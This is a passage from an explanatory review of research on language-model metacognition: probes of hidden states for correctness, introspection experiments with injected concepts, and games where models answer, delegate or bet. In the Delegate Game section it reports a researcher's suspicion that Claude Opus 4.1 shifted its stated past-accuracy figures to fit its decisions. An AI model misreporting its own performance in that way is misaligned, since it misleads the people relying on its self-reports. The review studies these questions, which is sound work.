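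Other research also finds that transfer depends on the kind of task. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Orgad and colleagues that probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but failed across very different ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports more positive results. Its probes predicted whether a model could recover the right answer from a given reasoning state. They scored above chance on 587 of 600 pairs of different tasks, but the average score for a Llama model was 0.65 between different types of reasoning and 0.71 within a type. Reasoning tasks may therefore share a weak signal, but there is little evidence of a strong one that works for every kind of question.

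### A probe for medical hazards

Researchers also train probes to predict whether a model needs a tool or what it will do just before it answers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, a probe for medical hazards had an AUROC of 98.2% on 400 cases, while the model itself, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, detected only 45.1% of the 144 hazards.

Comparing accuracies is fairer than subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and the model's output 70%, a gap of 26 points instead of the reported 53. The researchers also missed some of the model's detections because they searched its replies for phrases such as "call your doctor", which didn't match advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". An improved search raised the detection rate to 72.9%, which narrows the gap further.

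The probe may also have relied on simple features of the text. The probe's AUROC was 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing. Half the cases were written by physicians and half were real patient messages, and 66% of the physician-written cases were hazardous, compared with 6% of the patient messages. A classifier that only recognized which half a case came from would have an AUROC of 0.83.

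The researchers then tried four methods of correcting the output from inside the model, one of them on Steerling-8B, which represents medical concepts explicitly. For each method, they counted how many previously missed hazards the model now caught and how many previously detected hazards it now missed.

| Change to the model | Newly caught | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: switch off hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
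| Steerling-8B: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: fix 20 hazard-related features at high values | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

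Both vectors pointed from the average state for missed hazards toward the average for detected ones. At high strength they corrected some of the missed hazards, but even the best result left 76% uncorrected. These counts cover only hazardous cases, so a vector that made the model raise more alarms about everything would also appear to help. Fixing the 20 features had no effect, but neither did fixing random ones, so the intervention may have been too weak.

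The study shows how hard it can be to use information inside a model to improve its output. It isn't direct evidence about confidence, because a model could represent a case as dangerous without representing how likely that judgment is to be right.

### Why decodable does not mean used

A probe that predicts correctness may be picking up surface cues to a question's difficulty, or it may have found a by-product that no later step uses. Its success may also depend on labels that the model never had.

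To check for surface cues, researchers can train a second classifier on the question alone, or compare several attempts at the same question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why this matters. If a share λ of the pairs that an AUROC compares come from the same problem, then

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 - λ) × (AUROC between problems).

A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so its AUROC within problems is 0.5. With one attempt per problem, λ is 0, and the overall AUROC only measures how well the probe distinguishes between problems. Bulut reconstructed an earlier experiment in which a probe predicted success from the first four tokens of the reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 overall but 0.496 within problems.

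Bulut's test covers only the start of the reasoning, and a probe may find more later on. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states early in the reasoning added little to measures of difficulty when the probe compared different questions, but they still helped it distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues' early-stopping result doesn't show whether their probe could also make that distinction. A probe that only recognized easy problems would also beat a fixed stopping point, because it would stop early on those problems.

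A probe can also succeed by detecting features that are visible in the answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write the conclusions of logical arguments. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, while a hidden-state probe reached 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so their mistakes were easy to spot from the text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, train a probe on the numbers that represent the input words before the model processes them, a check that also applies here.

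Even if the information a probe finds goes beyond surface cues, the model may not use it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that refusing is the model's decision, so something inside the model must produce it. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and a model can produce an answer without representing whether it is correct. In the paper's experiments, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt.

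Steering can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds or whether that information is only a by-product. Ishraq and colleagues trained a probe to predict how long a Qwen model would reason about a maths problem, then shifted the model's hidden state along the probe's direction at one layer. Probes at later layers detected the change, but the model reasoned for just as long as before, so this direction didn't seem to control the length of its reasoning. However, they tried only one layer and one strength, and the probe's information was spread over at least 20 directions, so a broader change might have had an effect.

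A failed probe doesn't prove that a model lacks or ignores the information. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, adding a vector changed the model's output even though three methods had failed to read the answer from its hidden states.

A probe is also trained on answers labeled right or wrong, so it can learn which differences between hidden states go with right answers even if the model never learned to interpret those differences. Bad labels can even create a false signal. Villuri and colleagues found that when they labeled answers by keyword overlap, the labels partly reflected the answers' wording, so a probe could predict them without detecting correctness.

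One way to check a probe is to retrain it on shuffled labels. If it still does well, it is fitting noise. Another check is to compare it with what can be learned from the model's output. Villuri and colleagues did both when they asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model always answered "yes", so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.964, far better than with shuffled labels.

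However, most of this information was already in the model's output logits. The logit for "yes" was always higher than the logit for "no", so the model always answered "yes", but the difference between them separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off for this difference from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. That cut-off was chosen using labeled examples, but one chosen knowing only that half the conclusions were valid worked equally well.

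The same comparison is useful for correctness probes. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to signals from the output raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.002 to 0.060, depending on the model and task. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, the probe's advantage over the logit difference fell from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters. Still, a probe was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model judged wrongly, so the hidden states held some information that the model's answers did not reflect.

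## Whether models can read their own internal states

A model can describe its own processing correctly without having examined it. When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, several internal mechanisms contributed to the answer, including one that responds to sums near 92. When they asked how it had found the answer, the model described steps it had not used. For another calculation, rounding down 5 × √0.64, its description matched what had happened inside it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites these cases to show that models can report some of their computations but not others. However, even the correct description may not involve monitoring, because the steps were the obvious ones and a model trained on many worked solutions could list them from memory.

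*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a self-report to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact about itself before putting it into words. A model with a strong tendency to write "love" could fail this last condition by answering "I am thinking about love" without having represented that tendency.

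An accurate report can fail the second condition. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of eight language models to report their own internal quantities, such as how active one neuron was at a given token. After ordinary training on correct answers, the reports closely matched the real values on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model ran, the reports bore no relation to the new values in later layers and away from the end of the text. The models had apparently been estimating the neuron's activity from other information that usually correlates with it. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. When they trained the models on overwritten values as well, the reports followed the changes much more closely.

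A sound test of whether a model can read its internal states needs both natural and altered states. If the model is accurate only on natural states, it may be guessing from context. If it is accurate only on altered states, it may just be responding to the disturbance. In the two best-known experiments on introspection, Li and colleagues mainly tested natural states, and Lindsey tested altered ones.

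### Comparing a model with an outside observer

Another way to check a self-report is to ask whether an outsider could have produced it. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a report counts as introspection if it is accurate and the state it describes helped cause the report. The paper's example is a model that writes a sentence about elephants and then correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token.

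*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. The paper's stricter definition requires privileged access, meaning that the model must have a way of learning about its internal states that is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with equal or less computation.

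In one study, four OpenAI and Google models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at different temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they judged the temperature of their own sentences no better than other models did. However, temperature is unusually hard to introspect on because the software applies it after the network has produced its logits, so no hidden state contains it directly. Hidden states do contain some information about whether an answer is right, so a model could fail this test and still have access to its confidence.

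Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) got a positive result from a similar comparison in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and these models predicted them better than other models that had the same information. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) points out that such an advantage could also come from differences in the models' training or design. Such differences could also explain the small gap that Kadavath and colleagues found between two models' estimates of their own knowledge.

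Singh and colleagues add that a model could predict a property of its answer by computing the answer in advance and checking it for that property. That would be privileged access, since an outsider can't run the same computation, but the model wouldn't need to represent its own state. It would also be of limited use for judging confidence, because computing an answer early doesn't by itself show whether the answer is right.

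Singh and colleagues consider a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for instance between apartments. The researchers randomly chose how much each person cared about five attributes and never stated these weights. The models then reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. Their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices, compared with 0.10 and -0.01 for models without the training. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for people whose weights that training had not covered.

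These models clearly gained some accurate knowledge of themselves. But the training may have stored that knowledge as a fact, much as people know they prefer tea to coffee without observing themselves choose. Confidence changes from one question to the next, so a model can't rely on a stored fact to report it.

### Predicting labels made from activations

Li and colleagues adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a reading of their own brain activity and try to change it. They gave a model short first-person descriptions of moral or immoral behavior and recorded its hidden states. For each sentence, they averaged the states at one layer into a single list of numbers, h, and measured how far it lay along a chosen direction, w. The sentence then got the label

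1 if w · h > m, and 0 otherwise,

where m is the median, so that half of the sentences got each label. They showed the model up to 256 labeled sentences, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label a new one.

One of the directions came from a probe for moral content. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the hidden states vary along them. Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate with more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on the early principal components than on the later ones. In every case it fell well short of a classifier with full access to the hidden states. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

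Singh and colleagues showed that a model could do this task just by understanding the sentences. A label based on a direction for moral content mostly reflects whether the sentence describes something wrong, which is clear from the text. When they trained the probe on randomly shuffled moral labels, the resulting direction was still part of the model's hidden states but no longer matched any obvious meaning. The models' accuracy then fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

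Singh and colleagues applied their check to the principal components, using probes on the unprocessed input words (input embeddings). These probes matched or beat the models' own predictions.

One possible defense is that a random direction is too hard to learn from so few examples, since a hidden state contains thousands of numbers. Singh and colleagues repeated the shuffling test on a Qwen model that accepts much longer prompts, with enough examples to determine the direction, and got a similar result. These controls show that the original task doesn't require access to hidden states, though they can't show that the models lack it. Li and colleagues had themselves written that their method doesn't reveal abilities beyond those seen in ordinary learning from examples.

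The same dispute arises over beliefs. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prompts that contradicted a fact they had learned, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the hidden states encoded each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the models to predict the level. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues' classifiers, which used only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50% to 57% of the time. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30, but it shows that the names alone carry a good deal of information about the level.

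Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also inserted a hidden state that encoded the false answer while leaving the text unchanged, and the models' reports shifted. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because it shows that the reports depend on something inside the model. Singh and colleagues reply that if a model estimates the level from the names, changing its representation of "Rome" will change the estimate whether or not the model has access to the strength of its belief.

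### Changing activations on purpose

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could shift their activations deliberately. After showing the labeled examples, they told the model to imitate label 0 or label 1. In one version the model wrote its own sentence, and in the other the researchers supplied the sentence. They measured the effect as

d = (average w · h for label 1 - average w · h for label 0) / s,

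where s is the standard deviation within each group. A positive d means that the activations moved in the requested direction. The effect was largest for the moral direction, generally grew with model size, and was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence. For principal components up to the 32nd, the instruction moved the target direction more than it moved the others on average. For the 128th and later ones it did not.

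When the model writes its own sentence, it needs little self-knowledge to succeed, because it can write something kind and its activations will then look like those for a kind sentence. Supplying the sentence seems to prevent this, but Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that the model may still have been preparing to write a kind sentence, and that its hidden states could reflect this plan.

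Aoki and colleagues designed a test in which the text gives no clue to the target. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition it received a score from 0 to 100, based on a probe of its hidden states for a property such as positive sentiment. They told the model to maximize the score but not how it was calculated. In one condition the score rewarded positive activations, in another it rewarded negative ones, and in a third it was random.

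In the sentiment experiments, activations drifted toward the positive in all three conditions, even when the score rewarded the opposite. Across four models, three kinds of content and five layers, 45 of the 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. The effects were all small (d below 0.5) and concentrated in one dataset and one model. Some of them might simply be due to the scores the model received, which also differed between conditions, since a run of high scores could make the activations more positive. These results are weak evidence for deliberate control of hidden states, but the task is very demanding, so failing it doesn't rule out the ability.

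Lindsey gave Claude models a more direct instruction, which was to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. The models' activations resembled the vector for the word more when they were told to think about it, but still resembled it somewhat when they were told not to. The models can evidently change their activations when asked, but the prompt includes the word, so they don't have to identify it by examining their internal states.

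### Injected concepts

In his main experiment, Lindsey told a Claude model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials. He made a vector for each of 50 words by recording the model's activations for "Tell me about" that word and subtracting the average for other words. On injection trials, he added the vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. The model had to say whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word.

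Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding on about 20% of the trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. If half of the trials contain an injection, a model that always answers "no" is right 50% of the time, and one with a 20% success rate and no false alarms is right 60% of the time. Injection didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", a model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

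A second experiment is closer to how a model might use introspection in practice. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's response as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model responded that it was an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intended. It apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether an output was its own. A simpler possibility is that the injection made "bread" seem less out of place in the conversation.

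### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. Neither reported an injection in the 30 to 50 trials without one. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers, regardless of the injected concept.

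Detection and identification also responded differently when Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting the vector once the prompt ended. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in later layers. They conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. A guess may be correct simply because the injected vector makes the model more likely to write the word.

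Their other controls also weaken the case for detection. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At that layer, it still reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims, so a tendency to say "yes" to strange questions doesn't explain the whole effect.

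Singh and colleagues tested whether the models can tell an altered activation from an odd prompt. They added a third kind of trial, in which they insisted in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B labeled 48.5% of these trials "injection", compared with 10.9% of the real injections and none of the ordinary trials.

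They then let the models choose among three answers. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B responded with one of their two prompts.

| What happened | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, since the model attributed real injections to the prompt almost as often as to its activations. But it answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt. Much of this difference arose because the model more often reported that something had happened after a real injection. When it reported something, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% after a manipulated prompt. At best, then, the model could weakly distinguish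 the two, and with the other prompt it performed near chance.

A model that misidentifies the cause of a state may still be able to detect the state. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without identifying their causes. But their result undercuts the stronger claim that the models recognize interventions on their activations. They couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude models because outsiders have no access to those models' activations.

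### How detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, studied the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They found that some features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many different directions. These features suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no". A separate mechanism in later layers identifies the concept. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect a disturbance without identifying it. It is also compatible with Singh and colleagues' view that the models respond to anything irregular.

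A model's ability to detect an injection depends on how developers train it after its initial training on text. Before this later training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies, not after training on good replies alone.

Detection rates may be low partly because models detect some injections but don't report them. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald studied trials in which their models denied any injection. When they converted the hidden states at middle layers into next-token probabilities, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in trials without an injection. Later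 layers suppressed this difference before the model answered.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how early in training such a signal appears. They disturbed the activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B to identify the sentence. Early in training, a probe identified it 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. By the end of training on text, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The information was present long before the model could report it, although the probe had the advantage of learning from 288 labeled trials.

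The model's high final score doesn't imply a broad ability to inspect itself. Even before training, the same kind of probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time, because the network's structure carries traces of the disturbance forward. The disturbance was also four times the usual size of a hidden state. When Rubin and colleagues applied it at a slightly later layer, the finished model's score fell to 37.7%.

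### Reporting confidence and acting on it

None of these experiments on altered or relabeled activations measured whether a model can read its confidence. The closest evidence comes from Macar and colleagues, who found a direction that separated the concepts Gemma usually detected from those it usually missed. It pointed toward words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and away from "confused" and "ambiguous", and they suggest that it captures something like confidence. When they replaced the usually detected concepts' values along this direction with those of missed concepts, detection fell from 66% to 39%. But this only shows which injected vectors the model detects more easily, and natural differences in confidence are probably much subtler than an injected vector.

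A model could fail every test of introspection and still use its confidence, much as the rats' confidence affected how long they waited for a reward. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain size. The rule could be reliable without representing the state as its own. A similar rule that printed "I don't know" whenever a confidence signal was low would still be a form of control.

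An accurate report of confidence doesn't show that the model acts on that confidence. The report could also be a case of causal bypass, in which the model bases it only on the wording of the question. Singh and colleagues count the use of a state in later steps, for calibration, hedging or control, as one sign that the state represents something about the model's own processing. By that standard, evidence that confidence guides a model's decisions would strengthen the case for introspection.

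## Letting models pass, delegate or bet

Animal researchers infer confidence from what an animal chooses, such as whether it skips a test or keeps waiting for a reward. This approach also suits language models, whose descriptions of themselves may only repeat what people have written about their own minds. Researchers can use it on any commercial model, because it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

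### The Delegate Game

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), a model reads a hard question and either answers it or hands it to a teammate. Its goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team. To show how good the teammate is, the prompt begins with 50 other questions and marks which ones the teammate got right. It also lists the model's own answers to those questions, usually without marking them right or wrong.

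The model should answer a question itself when its chance of being right is higher than the teammate's. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model has a 0.9 chance on 60 of them and a 0.3 chance on the other 40. If the teammate gets 60% of each kind right, the model alone would get 66 right and the teammate alone would get 60. If the model hands over the 40 hard questions, the team gets 54 + 24 = 78. If it hands over 40 questions at random, the team gets about 64, fewer than the model would get alone. So if a team scores higher than both the model and the teammate would alone, the model must be delegating the right questions.

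The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual ones. Ackerman used a multiple-choice and a short-answer version of each set. Each model had already answered all the questions in an ordinary test, so Ackerman knew which ones it had got right.

A model could play well just by recognizing the kinds of question that tend to be hard. To account for this, Ackerman used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after removing what other variables can explain. These variables included the question's topic, its length and its share of characters that aren't letters. For the science questions, they also included human difficulty ratings. For models that reveal their token probabilities, Ackerman added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

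Across 17 models and four question sets, the partial correlation between getting a question right on the ordinary test and choosing to answer it in the game was at most 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation. Chance usually inflates the highest of several dozen results somewhat. Still, many models had correlations clearly above zero, and newer models generally did better.

Correctness is a demanding yardstick, because a model could follow its confidence faithfully and still do badly if that confidence is a poor guide. Ackerman also used the entropy of the model's answer probabilities on the ordinary test,

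H = -(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ...),

where each p is the probability of one answer option. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one option and highest when the options are equally likely. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Koriat and Goldsmith's students showed a similar pattern, since their decisions also followed their confidence more closely than their confidence followed the truth. A model can't read this entropy while it is deciding, because the probabilities come from its final layer. If the correlation reflects use of confidence, the model must be using some earlier state that varies with the entropy.

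### Why most models delegated badly

Only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of the better player, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most cases, the team did substantially worse than its better player would have done alone.

One reason is that some models were reluctant to delegate. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered all 50 earlier questions correctly. OpenAI's models had a significant bias toward answering in all but one of the tests that measured it. A model with this bias may have useful confidence but set its threshold for answering too low.

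Many models also relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with models delegating more on kinds of question they were good at. For example, several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they had done better than average on those questions. Together, surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the measures of confidence did.

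A model's confidence may also change between the ordinary test and the game. When models chose to answer, their answer differed from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions and gave different figures for its accuracy on the earlier questions (22%, 36% and 64%). Ackerman suspects it adjusted the figure to fit the decision.

A rival explanation of the successes is that the model never assesses its confidence. In the game, the letter for "delegate" and the possible answers share the probability for the next token, so a high probability on one answer would leave less for delegating. This resembles Carruthers's account of the macaques, in which a weak expectation of food makes the safer option more attractive. Confidence would still influence the decision, but without a separate monitoring step. To test this explanation, Ackerman had some models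 first choose only whether to answer or delegate, and asked for the answer afterward. The relationship between delegation and entropy weakened but generally remained.

The results also depend on how researchers offer the choice. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, surface cues affected their replies more than they affected decisions in the Delegate Game. In a simpler "Pass Game", models gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and scored zero for passing. Their decisions in this game were more closely related to their guesses about how hard people would find the question than their decisions in the Delegate Game were.

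Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it answered in the ordinary test, is told that its answer was wrong (which may be untrue), and must give a different one without seeing the original. Models changed their answers more often than when the prompt said only that their response had been lost, but even the best model achieved only about half of the possible increase. Models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, although a model that could anticipate its answers should have changed the confident ones too.

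### Keeping an answer or accepting a job

In Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw tests, models also said whether they would bet on each answer. The main score is how much more often a model withdraws wrong answers than right ones. Eight of the 20 models averaged a difference of at least 21 percentage points across five tasks. Five others, four of them Google's Gemini models, kept almost all their answers, right or wrong.

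This score was nearly unrelated to accuracy across all the models (the correlation was 0.16), although Cacioli reports that ranking the models by it largely reverses their order by accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, came 13th for accuracy and second for withdrawing right answers less often than wrong ones.

Some of the scores also depend on very few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, 39 points, but this includes a difference of 93 points on a task with 88 questions. The model got 97.7% of them right, so that difference depends on just two wrong answers. Without that task, its average would be about 26. Its lowest score on any task was 8, and Cacioli asked each question only once, so the rankings are uncertain.

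On six questions designed to mislead, 17 of the 20 models got every question wrong, yet kept and bet on all of their answers. Better control would not have helped these models, because their choices gave no sign that they doubted the answers.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered each model nine programming jobs in a row. Before working on a job, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. An accepted job paid $1 if the model succeeded and cost it $1 if it failed, and the model could see how its earlier jobs had turned out. The researchers selected jobs so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting or declining everything would earn nothing on average.

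All the models were overconfident, and they remained so after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many jobs and roughly broke even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to be choosier, accepting only about half of the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its estimates had not become any better at separating the jobs it could do from those it couldn't, so it had apparently improved its control without improving its monitoring.

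Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, and that overconfidence caused the losses. Wang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite when models kept answering despite large penalties. The conclusions differ partly because the researchers used different standards of rationality. Wang and colleagues compared decisions with one fixed rule, while Barkan and colleagues estimated each model's attitude to risk from its decisions. A model that accepts an even bet only with at least an 80% chance of winning breaks the fixed rule, but it can still count as rational if it is risk-averse.

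### One belief behind many answers

Suppose a model gives an event a 60% probability but refuses a bet that would be favorable at that probability. It may have no settled belief about the event, or it may have one but translate it inconsistently into numbers and choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by asking about the same case in many ways.

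The researchers used 500 cases in each of three domains. The model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, they collected 16 responses in separate queries. Three were probability judgments, one of them given as a plain number, and 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

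They then asked whether a single number for each case, z, could account for all 16 responses. They call z a latent variable, because nobody observes it directly and they have to infer it from the responses. It runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how strongly the model believes that, for example, the patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log(P / (1 - P)) = α + β log(z / (1 - z)),

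where P is the chance that the model says yes. They estimated α and β for each type of decision and required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is at the threshold

1 / (1 + exp(α / β)).

With α = 1.1 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.25, and a belief of 0.5 gives a 75% chance of a yes. Raising α to 5.5 and β to 5 leaves the threshold at 0.25 but increases that chance to over 99%. The larger β is, the more the model behaves as if it applies a strict cut-off.

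For new cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the probability judgments alone and used it to predict the decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability judgments. They measured success by concordance, which extends the AUROC to responses other than yes or no. Concordance was 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. For the best models, the plain numerical probability achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses together.

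Twelve of the decisions tested whether models respond to the stakes. They came from four problems, each presented in three ways. For each problem, the same decision maximizes the average score in all three versions.

| Say yes if the probability is above | Bet: gain if the event occurs, loss if not | Cost of missing a real case, compared with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 points, 1 point | 2 times |
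| 20% | 4 points, 1 point | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 points, 1 point | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 points, 1 point | 19 times |

Weaker models responded to how a decision was presented as well as to the stakes. For example, they often needed a stronger belief to say yes when the decision was presented as a bet. Such a model may have a consistent belief but apply it inconsistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder show in detail. Its thresholds were the closest to the instructed ones, and presentation had little effect on its decisions.

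### When stated beliefs and actions diverge

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that models often act against the beliefs they state. It asked seven models about future events and then had them bet on those events at market odds. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet against it if the market gives it 80%. Each model bet on the side favored by its stated belief at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the other side in a majority of cases.

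Nearly all the models had bet sensibly on a fair coin, so Pal and colleagues conclude that they understood the task. However, a model could pass the coin test by always backing the side with the lower market probability. Some of the mismatch may also have arisen because the models saw the market odds only when they placed their bets. A model might reasonably have taken the odds as evidence and revised its estimate, although its instructions were to bet according to its own beliefs.

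The mismatch was smaller in two other experiments. On trivia questions, models could use a search tool that always gave the right answer, and they generally used it more when their confidence was low. When a user told them an answer was wrong, they generally conceded more often if they had been less confident in it. Both links were mostly moderate, and a few models' tool use was almost unrelated to their confidence. GPT-4o defended its confident answers most consistently, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than much smaller open models.

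Better calibrated models were hardly more consistent. The average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, though this figure is very imprecise because it comes from only seven models. Pal and colleagues accept that their measures of confidence may have missed the state that guides the models' actions, or that the models may have no fixed confidence.

A model's action can also reflect information that its stated belief leaves out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a patient was to have a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has worked out about the patient, then also knowing its decision shouldn't help anyone predict whether the patient has the condition.

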